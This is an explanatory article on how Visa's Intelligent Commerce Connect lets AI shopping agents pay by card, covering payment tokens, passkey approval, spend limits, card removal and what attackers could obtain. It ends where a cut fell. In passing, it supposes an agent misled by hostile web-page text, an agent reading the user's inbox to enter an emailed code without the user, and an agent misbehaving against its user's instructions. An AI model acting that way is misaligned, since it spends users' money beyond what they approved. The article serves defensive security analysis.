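# Tokenization, authentication and spend controls in Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect

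## What Intelligent Commerce Connect is and how an agent pays by card

Intelligent Commerce Connect is a service from the card network Visa that lets businesses support card purchases by AI agents. An agent is AI software that searches for goods and pays for them on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks one to buy a pair of running shoes for at most $150. The agent finds a pair at $140, goes to the shop's checkout and pays with the user's card. But it could instead buy a $140 jacket or a $400 pair of shoes, because it may have misread the request or read text on a web page that someone wrote to mislead it. Visa's safeguards around the card payment are meant to prevent such purchases.

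### An ordinary card payment

Buying shoes online with a card involves the cardholder, the merchant and three other parties. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The acquirer is the bank or processor that submits card payments for the merchant. The network, in this case Visa, carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and sets the rules they both follow. Visa does not lend the cardholder money or hold the merchant's account.

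When the cardholder presses the pay button, the merchant sends an authorization request to the acquirer, which passes it through Visa to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open, that it has enough money or credit, and that the payment does not look like fraud. It then approves or declines the payment, and its response returns by the same route within seconds.

So far, the issuer has only set $140 aside. The money moves at settlement, typically a day or more later, once the merchant has confirmed the sale (often when the shoes ship). The issuer pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer credits the merchant, minus fees. Before settlement, the merchant can still cancel the order without having to send money back. The final amount can also differ from the authorized one, for instance if half the order is out of stock.

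An authorization gives the issuer a card number, an amount, the merchant's name and line of business, and some details of how the buyer presented the card. It does not normally list the items bought, so the issuer can't distinguish a $140 pair of shoes from a $140 jacket sold by the same sports shop.

### What changes when software fills in the checkout

When a person shops online, they pick the shoes, read the total and type in the card number themselves, so correct card details are decent evidence that the cardholder wanted that particular purchase. They are much weaker evidence when an agent shops, because the user approved only an instruction, such as "running shoes, at most $150", and software chose the product and the shop. The card details can all be correct even when the agent has bought something the user didn't want.

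The crudest way to let an agent pay is to give it the card number. The only hard limits are then the card's available credit and the issuer's fraud checks. The $150 limit exists only as text in the agent's instructions, and the agent has to enforce it, so it offers little protection if the agent itself goes wrong. Much of what Visa has built can be understood as an attempt to enforce that limit outside the agent.

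Merchants have a different problem, because an agent at the checkout is a bot. Visa points out in an article on trust in agentic commerce (the industry's term for shopping through agents) that merchants have spent years learning to spot and block bots. A merchant that blocks the agent loses a sale, but one that lets in all automated visitors also lets in bots that test stolen cards.

In Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 28 July, chief executive Ryan McInerney listed four things buyers and sellers would need to trust before agentic commerce is widely adopted. The payment must be secure, the agent must have authority to act, the transaction must reflect what the consumer intended, and there must be protections if something goes wrong. Card networks have decades of practice with securing payments and providing protections when something goes wrong. Intent is harder to check because an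 ordinary authorization gives the issuer nothing to compare the purchase with.

### What Visa announced in April 2026

Visa (2026) announced Connect on 8 April 2026 as a single integration with four functions, which the company named but barely explained:

- Payment initiation, which means starting a card payment at an agent's request.
- Tokenization, which replaces the card number with a payment token, a substitute number that the network can restrict to one agent.
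- Spend controls, which are limits on what the agent may pay.
- Authentication, which means checking identity, for example by having the cardholder approve with a passkey (a cryptographic key on the user's device that a fingerprint, face or PIN unlocks).

Two of these terms, "spend controls" and "authentication", are ambiguous. Visa did not specify in the announcement who sets the spend controls. In an analyst's note, *Visa establishes an early position in agentic commerce infrastructure*, McKee (2026) calls them "merchant-defined", but in the developer documentation the cardholder approves the limit. These controls protect different people. A merchant's own cap on agent purchases does not protect a cardholder whose agent is about to make an unwanted $400 purchase that the merchant would accept. "Authentication" can mean verifying the identity of the cardholder or of the agent, and both checks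 are necessary.

Visa is selling Connect to three groups. Agent builders can use it to let their software pay, and can keep whichever major token vault they already use (a secure store that holds card details and issues references to them). Merchants can accept payments from agents that use different technical protocols, and can make their product listings and prices readable on AI platforms. The third group, which Visa calls enablers, is companies that process payments for merchants. Visa offers to coordinate transactions for them and handle compliance with PCI, the card industry's data security standard.

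Connect also lets agents pay with non-Visa cards, though Visa says in a footnote that this is "subject to availability." Visa did not list the other networks or say which safeguards apply to their cards. Those payments run through the other networks' own interfaces, so a user who enrolls a non-Visa card may not get the same limits as one who enrolls a Visa card.

The first pilot partners were Amazon's cloud business AWS, the Abu Dhabi property developer Aldar, and five smaller companies: Diddo, Highnote, Mesh, Payabli and Sumvin.

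### Three layers with similar names

Connect is easy to confuse with Visa Intelligent Commerce, which is older. Visa unveiled Visa Intelligent Commerce in April 2025 to open its network to developers whose agents search, recommend and pay, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa now uses that name both for a set of programming interfaces that process agent purchases on Visa cards and for its whole portfolio of agent products, including Connect.

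A business integrates with the Visa Acceptance Platform, a separate suite of payment tools for online and in-app checkouts. It uses that platform to reach Connect, which links the Intelligent Commerce interfaces to those of other networks and to several agent protocols. The shoe shop in the example would therefore integrate only once. If the agent pays with a Visa card, the Intelligent Commerce interfaces handle the purchase. If it pays with another network's card, Connect routes the purchase to that network's interfaces. The protocols stay separate, as TechInformed's *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments* notes, but the merchant doesn't have to build a payment integration for each.

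Visa's detailed technical documentation is a developer guide to a service on the Acceptance Platform, which is called "Intelligent Commerce" in the guide, not "Connect". Using the guide to work out what Connect's safeguards do therefore requires an inference. That inference is fairly safe for Visa cards, because Visa said at launch that Connect integrates the Intelligent Commerce interfaces, but it is much weaker for other cards.

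### Where the product stands in the market

The fullest outside assessment of Connect is by McKee, an analyst at S&P Global's 451 Research, and is dated 5 June 2026. Visa licensed the reprint, so the company would not mind customers reading it, although it lists weaknesses.

McKee sees Connect as a translation layer. Several companies have released competing ways for agents to identify themselves and pay, none has become the standard, and merchants do not want to build for all of them. Visa offers to handle the differences for them. Its reach, its existing checkout tools and its experience with tokens are hard for a start-up to match. Merchants also have some interest in agent purchases. In a 2026 S&P survey, 68% of merchants thought agents could initiate at least a tenth of their online transactions within three years.

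Connect's value as a translator between standards will shrink if the market settles on one. McKee notes that EMVCo, the standards body jointly owned by the major card networks, has so far stayed largely out of public work on agent payments, and that an open standard from EMVCo or a regulator would make Connect less distinctive. Connect also creates friction with Visa's own partners. Acquirers can resell it under their own brand, but large merchants can bypass them by going straight to Visa. Some merchants may not want a card network to have more influence over how they sell.

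### How much agents are buying

Visa's most prominent deal so far is with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 10 June 2026, the two companies announced that they would build Visa's payment tools into OpenAI's products. Riley (2026), in *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users*, reports that payments will run within permissions that the user defines, such as spending caps, merchant categories and required approvals, and that Visa will handle refunds and chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute). The companies gave no launch date. An earlier OpenAI shopping feature, Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025 and let people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, but it never caught on and OpenAI scaled it back in early 2026.

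"We are seeing adoption for shopping, but not yet for autonomous payments," Visa CEO McInerney told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, the trade outlet PYMNTS reports in *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*. People compare products with a chatbot and then pay on the seller's own site. McInerney blamed a lack of trust. The next day, Visa (2026) published a survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% of respondents said they would trust Visa to handle agents' transactions. Visa has a product to sell, however, and the 61% figure reflects what people say about the brand rather than how they use their cards.

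By late October Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live and expected to double that in the coming months, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). That is up from December 2025, when Visa counted just over 20 agents and agent enablers integrating directly with Intelligent Commerce, as TechInformed reports. But Visa has not disclosed how many of the 281 billion transactions it processed in its latest financial year came from agents. McInerney said "it all remains very small" next to the rest of the business, and he expected that to hold for the coming year.

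The closest available estimate comes from research cited in July by Mastercard, a Visa competitor. Hobart-Williams notes that it put agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. If that is accurate, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase, and people seem to be trusting agents with cheaper things first.

Businesses may adopt agent payments sooner than shoppers. On 20 October, Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) described a pilot with the billing companies BILL and Billtrust in which agents start and complete invoice payments without a human authenticating them. An agent has less to get wrong with an invoice than with a retail purchase, because the invoice already names the payee and the amount. Most recently, Visa announced a new version of Visa CLI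 on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Visa CLI is a wallet for AI agents and a separate product from Connect.

*Visa Unveils Agentic Commerce Platform for Merchants* (Nawrocki, 2026) described Connect on launch day as a pilot, with general availability still to come. In early June, McKee still described it as a pilot, with the coding platform Replit as an eighth partner and wider availability planned "throughout 2026". There appears to have been no public announcement since then that the pilot has ended. The figure of 50 live partners does not show whether it has, because that figure covers Visa's agent business as a whole.

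All this leaves very little public evidence on how often agent purchases go wrong. Visa has not published a rate of fraud, error or dispute for them. Early figures would probably understate how often purchases go wrong when an agent shops alone. Visa writes that the vast majority of deployments so far have kept a human in the loop, and a person who looks at the basket before paying will catch a mistake like the $140 jacket.

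On 5 November, Visa (2026) released a laboratory benchmark of the shopping step, in which 22 AI models from 12 labs attempted 15 buying tasks, such as choosing a TV for a customer who had not spelled out what they needed. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst passed 28.9%. A run could fail even if the model chose the right product, because the model also had to learn enough about the customer to justify the choice. The test involves no card limits or issuer checks, so it does not measure how many of the bad choices a payment safeguard would have caught. A spending cap, however, would not stop an agent from buying the wrong TV within budget.

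## Enrolling a card and giving the agent a token

Before an agent can buy the running shoes, its user has to add a card to it, much as they would to a phone wallet. Visa calls this step enrollment. It replaces the card number twice, once for storage and once for payment, and the payment replacement belongs to one agent.

### From card number to active enrollment

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) covers enrollment for a business that runs its own shopping agent. The business first sends the card number to Visa's Token Management Service, a token vault. The vault stores the number and returns an ID called an instrument identifier. The business can then store that ID in its database instead of the card number.

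Next, the network issues a payment token. To do so it needs at least the card number and expiry date, according to Visa's *Token Management Service Developer Guide*. The payment token looks like an ordinary card number, so it fits into existing checkout forms. In Visa's sample data, a card number starting with 4111 has a payment token starting with 4895.

The agent then sends an enrollment request containing the instrument identifier, the user's phone number, another identifier such as an email address, and details of the device. Visa's platform replies with the status PENDING, which changes to ACTIVE once the user proves they are the cardholder. This step also sets up a passkey for approving later purchases. Without the cardholder check, a thief with a stolen card number could enroll the card with their own agent. The vault doesn't make this check. In the guide's example, a new instrument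 identifier is marked ACTIVE straight away, but that only means the vault has stored a number.

Companies arrange these steps differently. Juspay, a payments company, creates the payment token and passkey before enrolling the card with Visa. Basis Theory, which runs its own vault and connects agent builders to Visa, used to keep a card pending until the cardholder had verified it, but has deprecated that system. In the replacement, described in its *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, the company registers the card without verification and asks the cardholder to approve each spending limit instead. A thief could now register a stolen card, but still couldn't spend through Visa's program without passing the cardholder check.

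### Vault references and payment tokens

Payment companies call both replacements "tokens", although they do different jobs. An instrument identifier is a vault reference. It has meaning only in the vault that created it, so a shop that received one at checkout could not charge it. If a business pays with a vault reference alone, Visa's service looks up the card number and sends it to the issuer. The reference protects the business's database, but the card number still travels through the payment system.

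A payment token replaces the card number, so the merchant and the acquirer handle only the token, and the network or the issuer maps it back to the card. When a customer initiates the purchase, the token also needs a cryptogram, a short-lived code showing that this use of the token is genuine. Visa's terms forbid businesses from keeping their own list of which token belongs to which card number, since anyone who stole the list could use it to turn tokens back into card numbers.

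This distinction helps explain what Visa meant when it called Connect "token vault-agnostic" in the launch announcement. According to The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments*, a business need not commit to a single token vendor. A shopping app that already stores its customers' cards in another company's vault should not have to move them to Visa's or ask customers to enter them again. But the card network can't use the app's existing vault references, so a party with access to the card number, normally the vault, still has to obtain a payment token for each card.

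Despite the slogan, Visa's developer guide covers only cards stored in Visa's own vault, because Visa's passkey service requires it. The guide was last revised in December 2025, four months before Visa announced Connect, and Connect may well accept cards stored in other vaults. Basis Theory shows that an outside vault can work with Visa Intelligent Commerce, at least for a company that has built its own connection.

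### Which cards qualify

According to its getting-started page for developers, Visa accepts credit, debit and prepaid cards. The network must be able to issue a token for the card, and the card must be enrolled in the Cloud Token Framework, Visa's system for payment tokens held online. The page gives a rule for card types, and a particular bank's card may still not work.

Basis Theory has published the most specific coverage list and has since changed it. The table compares Visa's rule with an earlier and a later edition of *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*.

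| Type of card | Visa's rule | Basis Theory, earlier edition | Basis Theory, later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit and debit | Eligible if the conditions above are met | Supported for most banks | Supported for most banks |
| Chase-branded | No exclusion listed | Not supported | Rejected at enrollment |
| Prepaid | Eligible on the same conditions | Not mentioned | Rejected at enrollment |
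| Small-business and commercial | No exclusion listed | Not supported | Rejected at enrollment |
| Issued outside the US | No exclusion listed | May enroll, then fail at payment | Rejected at enrollment |

Both editions name only Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Capital One as confirmed issuers. The change for foreign cards helps users, who now learn that a card doesn't work when they add it rather than when the agent reaches the checkout. Basis Theory's list directly contradicts Visa's rule on prepaid cards. Basis Theory applies these exclusions itself, using the leading digits that identify a card's issuer and type, so a rejection does not prove that Visa would have refused the card. The check works only when those digits reveal the card's type.

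The later list may itself be out of date, because it belongs to the deprecated system. The newer documentation has no list of banks. Basis Theory's *Errors and Recovery* tells developers that the issuer or the network decides whether a card is ineligible, and gives them a reason code for each refusal. Crossmint (2026) launched a service on 2 June that was limited to eligible US-issued Visa credit and debit cards. This limit is consistent with the list, but it is not independent confirmation, because Crossmint built its service on Basis Theory.

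On 13 November, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking purchases by AI agents to which customers had given their credit cards. This is separate from whether the bank's cards can be enrolled in Visa's program, but it suggests that one of the largest US issuers is wary of the cruder alternative of giving an agent the card number itself.

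Basis Theory warns developers that if the network refuses to enroll a card, the refusal does not authorize them to pay with the real card number instead. An agent builder that already has the number could ignore the warning, and the user would lose the protection of the payment token, possibly without knowing it.

### Tying the token to an agent

A company must be registered as a token requestor to obtain payment tokens, and the network gives it a token requestor ID. The sample response in Visa's developer guide includes both the token and this ID.

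When an enabler (a company such as Basis Theory that connects other companies' agents to Visa) registers a new token requestor, it must set the requestor type to AI_AGENT. It also supplies the company's legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus either a business identifier such as a tax number or details of its acquirer. These fields identify who is responsible for the agent but include almost nothing about how the agent's software works or how reliably it follows instructions.

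Visa reviews some of the product before launch. Basis Theory tells its clients that Visa's legal department requires two videos, one of a user adding a card and one of a user approving a purchase with a passkey. Both videos concern what the user sees, and an agent that interprets the request correctly in a video could still misinterpret a later one.

Visa states on its Intelligent Commerce product page that the credentials are "bound to that agent" and work only for purchases the agent makes on the user's behalf. Visa also notes there that the product is still in development and that the features shown are "potential", so the claim is better read as a description of the design than as a test result. The technical documentation partly supports the claim. A company that connects directly to Visa needs its own requestor ID and a client certificate, a digital file that proves the identity of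 the system making the call. It must also register its agent so that Visa can check the agent's signature when it requests a usable token. Another company that knows only the token number has none of these.

### One ID per company, or an enabler in between

Visa offers two ways to connect, and they differ in who holds the requestor ID. In the direct model, the agent's company holds the ID and manages its own tokens and passkeys. Visa recommends this model for a single branded agent. In the enabler model, the enabler holds the ID and makes the calls to Visa for many agent companies. The enabler adds a relationship ID to every call so that Visa can tell those companies apart.

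Problems are easier to reason about in the direct model. If one company's agent starts misusing cards, Visa should be able to stop serving that company's ID without affecting anyone else. This is an inference from the model's structure, since the developer pages don't describe how to cut off an agent. However, the company has to get certified by Visa, manage encryption keys and maintain the connection itself. Connecting to Visa's test environment alone takes about ten business days.

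When clients connect through an enabler, whether the network can block one without affecting the others depends on how the IDs are set up. According to Visa's comparison of the models, client companies do not hold their own requestor IDs. If many clients share one ID, blocking it would cut them all off, and stopping a single client would depend on the relationship ID or the enabler's own controls. However, Basis Theory's *Agentic Payments Overview* states that the company registers a requestor ID for each client with each network. Its earlier *Agentic Payments* states that Basis Theory itself holds the registrations. The two descriptions are compatible if Basis Theory administers a separate ID on each client's behalf, and Visa's onboarding interface does let an enabler register its clients individually. Separate IDs would let the network stop one client while the others keep working.

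Even separate IDs may not isolate individual agents. If one company runs a shopping assistant and a travel assistant under the same requestor ID, both count as one requestor in Visa's token system. Basis Theory's old system linked cards to particular agents, but in the new one, described in *Payment Methods*, the agent's ID is an optional label that "does not authorize the caller". The new system puts the restriction on each spending limit instead. That is a sensible place to control how much an agent can spend, but for a company with several agents, "company-specific" may be a more accurate description than "agent-specific".

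### Removing a card

Visa's developer guide has no call for unenrolling a card, which a user who stops trusting the shopping agent will want to do. It has calls for enrolling a card; creating, changing and cancelling an instruction (the record of what the agent may buy); retrieving credentials; and confirming a purchase. The nearest equivalent to unenrolling is to delete the instrument identifier from the vault, but Visa does not specify in the guide whether that also cancels the payment token or any instructions the user has already approved.

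According to Basis Theory's documentation, deleting the stored card from the vault cancels nothing in its new system. The business must delete the "payment method", the record that registers the card for agent purchases. This cancels every spending limit attached to that record, including the copies held by Visa, and prevents the agent from obtaining new credentials. In the old system, deleting an enrollment made any later attempt to retrieve credentials fail but left its instructions marked as approved, so a developer who checked only the status would wrongly conclude that the agent could still pay.

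Deletion can also fail. If Visa doesn't confirm that a spending limit has been cancelled, the limit stays active in Basis Theory's system until the business repeats the request. Basis Theory also lets a business register the same card twice, so deleting one record could leave the other working. Basis Theory requires its clients to let users remove a card at any time, but users still have to trust the app to find and delete every registration.

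Basis Theory notes that the card network can cancel an instruction when the underlying payment token is suspended, so an instruction can end without any action by the agent's company. Under Visa's terms, Visa or another card network can also, at its discretion, ask a business to delete any payment token. The business must then make "commercially reasonable efforts" to comply, which is a weaker control than the network disabling the token itself.

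### What an attacker gets

How much a token helps depends on where the attacker breaks in. If the agent buys the shoes with a payment token and criminals later steal the shop's payment records, they get the token but not the card number. To make another customer-initiated purchase, they would need a fresh cryptogram, which they can't request with just a copied token number. If they had stolen a card number instead, they could try it at other online shops until the issuer blocked the card. The shop's records may still reveal the user's name, address and order, and if the user once saved the real card there while shopping by hand, that number is exposed too. Deleting the agent's enrollment would stop new agent purchases but would not recover any of this data.

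A leak from the agent's own systems can be more serious. Instrument identifiers are useless by themselves, but the same systems also hold the keys used to send requests to the vault. Visa warns in its developer guide that security keys "can be used to make any request, including payments." With a separate encryption key, a business can also have the vault return unmasked payment details, so an attacker who stole both keys might recover card numbers that the business had chosen not to store. Deleting one user's enrollment does not disable a stolen key. The business has to replace its keys, and it can also remove the affected merchant account's access to the vault, which blocks that account from using any token in the vault, including those it created.

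The leak might also include a credential that the agent has retrieved but not yet used. Basis Theory calls these "bearer credentials", meaning that whoever has one can try to use it. It returns each credential only once, does not store it, and tells developers never to send one to its support staff. The agent still handles the credential at checkout, and a careless developer could let it end up in a log file. The loss should be limited to one purchase, because each credential is issued for a particular amount. Deleting the enrollment prevents new credentials from being issued, but Basis Theory has no operation for voiding an existing one.

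If another company's agent copies only the token number, it can't pose as the registered requestor and obtain a new cryptogram. The protection is less certain if the agent copies a complete, unused credential. In the description of its public code repository for agent developers, Visa (2025) says that agents would initially pay by filling in the merchant's guest checkout form. The form receives the same numbers whichever agent types them. Visa says it will check the merchant and the amount when the payment arrives, which would stop the copying agent from using the credential at a different shop. The check might not stop a different order for the same amount at the same shop, unless the merchant separately checks which agent is visiting. Deleting the enrollment would block the next credential but might leave the copied one usable.

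Tokenization protects the card number and limits who can use the token, but it cannot ensure that the agent buys what the user wanted. If the user's own agent orders a $140 jacket instead of the running shoes, it uses a genuine token issued to the right company, and the card number remains safe.

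## Confirming that the cardholder approves

Visa collects evidence that the cardholder agreed to a purchase by having them approve each instruction on their phone or computer, using the passkey they set up when adding the card. A payment token does not provide this evidence.

### How a passkey works

A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The user's device creates the pair, keeps the private key and shares the public one. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but can't produce one. Visa tells merchants that, in its version, each card number has its own keys and the private key never travels over the network.

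When the user has to approve something, Visa sends the device a challenge, which is a random value used only once. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face, PIN or pattern, and the device signs the challenge together with the address of the website. Visa then checks the signature with the public key. A criminal who recorded the signature could not reuse it, because the next challenge would be different.

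The key works for only one website, which Visa calls the relying party. Suppose a criminal copies Visa's approval page, puts the copy at a slightly different address and texts the user a link. The copy may fool the user, but the browser has no key for that address, so the criminal gets no signature. One-time codes lack this protection. If the user types a code into the fake page, the criminal can type it into the real one before it expires.

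A passkey check proves only that somebody unlocked a registered device, so a teenager who knows the PIN to a parent's phone can pass it.

### Registering a device

Before the user sees a passkey prompt, the agent's company sends Visa a request that identifies the payment token, the device, the merchant and the amount. Visa lists three possible responses in its developer guide:

- AUTHENTICATE means that the card already has a passkey on this device, so the user can approve straight away.
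- AUTHENTICATION_REGISTRATION means that there is no passkey yet but the issuer has accepted the device. The user creates a passkey.
- STEP_UP_AUTHENTICATE means that there is no passkey and the issuer wants more evidence that this is the cardholder. The user must pass step-up verification (an extra identity check by the issuer) before creating one.

For step-up verification, the issuing bank can send a code by text message, email or online banking. It can also have the user confirm in the bank's app, phone customer service or take a call from the bank. In Visa's sample data, the phone number and email address are partly hidden, which suggests they come from the bank's records and that a thief can't just supply new ones. Once the user enters the right code, Visa changes its response to AUTHENTICATION_REGISTRATION.

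A passkey is therefore only as trustworthy as the check that came before it. A thief who has a stolen card number and tricks the cardholder into reading out a code could register their own phone, then approve purchases with their own fingerprint. Visa's (2026) design rules for the passkey screens show a confirmation email being sent after a user enrolls at a merchant. The email would help the victim only if it went to the victim's address, not one the thief typed in.

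Emailed codes are also weaker when the agent can read the user's inbox, because it could enter the code without the user. Somebody would still have to unlock the device to create the passkey.

The issuer can apparently also accept a device without contacting the cardholder. In an old description of a test version, Cardinal Commerce, Visa's authentication subsidiary, said Visa would require the issuer's extra check on every new device and create the keys only after that check. Visa's more recent *Payment Passkey* describes devices that are eligible for a passkey without the check. Skipping the check saves honest users a step, but if an issuer wrongly accepts a thief's phone, the cardholder may never receive a code that would warn them.

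Many passkeys sync between devices through a cloud account, but Visa ties each payment passkey to one card and one device, so a user who buys a new phone normally has to register again. According to Basis Theory's *React Agentic*, the company's software re-enrolls a user who tries to approve an instruction on an unfamiliar device, unless the developer chooses to decline the attempt. Declining protects better against a thief using another phone, but it also blocks a cardholder who has replaced a lost phone.

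Visa still labels the service a pilot and warns developers that it might contain bugs. It is also reaching banks gradually. In India, for example, it started with one issuer, IDFC FIRST Bank, according to Biometric Update's *Visa expands payment passkeys from issuer rollout to AI agent commerce*.

### Approving the card and approving the purchase

Setting up the card and approving an instruction can look similar on a phone, but they serve different purposes. In the older system that Basis Theory documents, the user first enters a code and creates a passkey to show that the card is theirs. This step doesn't set a spending limit or approve a purchase. The agent can't obtain credentials until the user later approves a particular instruction with the passkey.

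Basis Theory's replacement system combines adding a card with approving a spending limit. The approval steps in its *Allowance Verification* include choosing where to receive a code, entering it and completing the passkey check. This is quicker, but users who think they are only adding a card might also be approving a spending limit, so the wording on the screen matters more.

The approval covers only the user's instruction, because in Visa's guide the user gives it before the agent displays any products. The user of the shoe-shopping agent would approve "running shoes, at most $150" and then choose a pair by tapping or sending a chat message in the agent's own app, without a second passkey check. If the agent then reports a different product to Visa, the earlier approval will still be genuine, even though the user didn't choose that product.

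The order is different in Singapore, where Juspay has been letting selected users buy through its own agent. Juspay's *VISA Agentic Transactions* describes a flow in which the company creates the instruction only after the user has chosen a product and a card and passed the passkey check. The user knows what they are approving and can notice if the basket contains a jacket instead of the shoes. But they have to be present for every purchase, so the agent can't buy the shoes overnight when the price drops.

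### How Visa learns of the approval

The agent's company reports the result of the check to Visa in a group of fields called assurance data. The table shows which requests need this data, according to Visa's guide.

| Request to Visa | Assurance data |
|---|---|
| Enroll a card | Optional |
| Create an instruction | Required |
| Change an instruction | Required |
| Cancel an instruction | Required, including an ID from the authentication |
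| Retrieve a payment credential | Not among the listed fields |
| Confirm that a purchase is complete | Not among the listed fields |

The rule for changes keeps an agent from raising its own spending limit. If an agent with a $150 limit finds a $400 pair of shoes, the company must send assurance data with the new amount to raise the limit. An old signature should not work, because it was made in response to an earlier challenge.

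The rule for cancellations is harder to justify. It prevents someone else from cancelling a user's instruction, but an unwanted cancellation would do much less harm than an agent that nobody can stop quickly. If the company discovers at night that its agent is misbehaving, the cardholder may be asleep and unable to approve the cancellation. The company may be able to avoid this problem, because Basis Theory lets it delete an instruction with an ordinary request from its server, at least in Basis Theory's older system.

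Credential retrieval gives the agent a credential it can use to pay. The retrieval request has no fields for assurance data, so the agent can make it without the user, and protection at that step has to come from the limits in the instruction.

To create an instruction, a company must provide assurance data that states the method of verification, the result and the time. The guide lists the signed passkey data as optional. Based on the field list alone, a company could report a successful check without sending the signature that proves it, though Visa may well require more than the list shows. Basis Theory is stricter with its business customers. It requires the passkey result and validates it with Visa before activating a spending limit. It tells developers that "nothing your client sends", such as a message from the user's browser, can activate a limit on its own. A hacked shopping app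 therefore can't activate a limit just by reporting that the user agreed.

### What the user sees

In Visa's design rules, the user taps "Pay" and a Visa page opens in a new tab with a payment summary and a "Verify now" button. The device then shows its usual fingerprint or face prompt, and the user returns to the merchant. Because Visa hosts the summary page, the agent's app can't change it to show a smaller amount, which is useful when the agent may be at fault.

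The little information on the page still comes from the agent's company, though. Basis Theory tells developers that the passkey prompt for an instruction shows either a description or the merchant's name. Its example of a description is "plan and book a trip to Europe", with a limit of $500. The prompt always puts the word "to" before the description, so developers have to write a phrase that fits after it. A user who sees the description learns what the agent intends to do but not where it will spend the money. If the prompt shows the merchant's name instead, the user can't tell whether the agent is buying shoes or a jacket.

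In Visa's guide, the sample request for creating an instruction contains the prompt "Authorize payment to Best Buy", a product description that reads only "description", and a limit of $10,000. This is placeholder data that no customer approved, but it shows that the format allows a vague prompt to accompany a large limit. Visa requires the company to send an amount when it requests the passkey check, so the summary page can show the amount and probably does. Neither Visa nor Basis Theory says that the user must see the full limit, the expiry time and the description together.

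The signature doesn't prove what the user saw either. In an ordinary passkey check, it covers the challenge and the website address but not the words on the page, so Visa has to keep its own record of what it displayed for each challenge. Mastercard and Google have proposed a different approach called Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkey standards, Verifiable Intent puts the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction into one tamper-resistant record. This record would make it easier to compare the purchase with the instructions later, but would not show whether the user had read them.

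Many users probably won't read the payment page carefully before approving a purchase. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) studied the list of permissions that Android phones used to show before installing an app. They found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of the 308 people in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. People should read and understand a payment page more often, because a price is easier to understand than a technical permission and they have an obvious reason to check it. This advantage may shrink if an agent requests approval several times a day and the user gets into the habit of touching the fingerprint sensor without reading.

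Basis Theory does not notify users itself and suggests that apps send them an approval link by chat, text message or email. This could create another bad habit, because people who get used to tapping payment links in messages are easier targets for a fake one. A criminal can't obtain a passkey signature through a fake page, but can use the page to claim that the passkey has failed and request a card number and a code instead. With those, the criminal can try to register a new device.

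### Who pays for fraud after a passkey check

A passkey check can also change who bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. When a cardholder reports an online payment as fraud, the merchant normally bears the loss, but it can move to the issuer if the cardholder passed an approved identity check. This liability shift gives merchants a financial reason to accept an extra step at checkout. Corbado, a vendor of passkey software, lists the liability shift among the main elements of Visa Secure, Visa's program for authenticating online payments.

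A two-digit code called the electronic commerce indicator records what kind of check took place. For Visa payments, 05 means the cardholder passed authentication, and 07 means the online payment was made without authentication. Visa's developer guide shows both as sample responses to the same request, which includes passkey data. A company therefore has to check the response rather than assume that every payment with passkey data will get an 05.

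Visa promises only "eligibility for liability shift". The payment must still meet the rules of Visa's authentication program, and the shift applies to fraud claims. If a user approved the instruction but received the wrong product, any remedy depends on refund and dispute rights.

It is also unclear which indicator an agent's purchase would get. The two samples in the guide are for an ordinary passkey payment, and the sample response to an agent's credential request contains only a transaction ID and a status. An agent that pays by filling in a shop's checkout form can't pass the indicator on, because a normal form has no field for it. Visa might add it when the payment reaches the network, but a merchant should not assume the liability shift applies just because the user approved with a fingerprint earlier.

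### Paying invoices without a person at the checkout

In Visa's October 2026 invoice pilot with BILL and Billtrust, a person decides which invoices to pay before the agent reaches the checkout. According to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026), the buyer approves the invoice and the payment instructions. BILL's agent then goes to the supplier's payment website, where Billtrust recognizes it as a registered agent and lets it pay with a tokenized credential.

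This mostly removes clerical work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) explains that a business may approve an invoice in its accounting software and still have an employee log in to the supplier's website to pay it. That employee is often confirming a decision someone else has already made. The agent doesn't need the employee's password, and Billtrust's check on the agent can replace the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

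Two kinds of evidence therefore replace the passkey check: the buyer's approval in BILL's system, and proof that the software using the supplier's website is BILL's registered agent. Proof of the agent's identity does not show that anyone approved the invoice it is paying, so the process depends heavily on BILL keeping accurate approval records and on the agent following them. The companies have not said publicly whether Visa receives evidence of each invoice approval or relies on BILL for it, or how many payments the agents have made.

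In *AI agents and security*, Visa argues that business payments by agents may need human review at key decision points "on some occasions". For invoices, the key decision is the original approval. If an employee approves a convincing fake, the agent will pay it, and a colleague no longer visits the supplier's website, where they might have noticed something odd. Visa has a separate tool for checking that suppliers are legitimate, but it is still being piloted and is due for general release in 2027, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026).

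## Setting what the agent may spend

How well a passkey approval protects the user depends on the instruction it covers. Each instruction contains one or more mandates, each recording something the agent may buy, the maximum amount and when the permission ends. Users normally type a request into a chat, and the agent's company turns their words into these fields as data that Visa's systems can process.

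### The fields of an instruction

Visa's developer guide gives the example of a customer who wants men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with positive ratings, for no more than $150. The guide doesn't include the resulting instruction, so the table shows what it could look like, using the guide's fields. The one-week expiry is an assumption, because Visa requires an expiry time and the customer didn't mention one.

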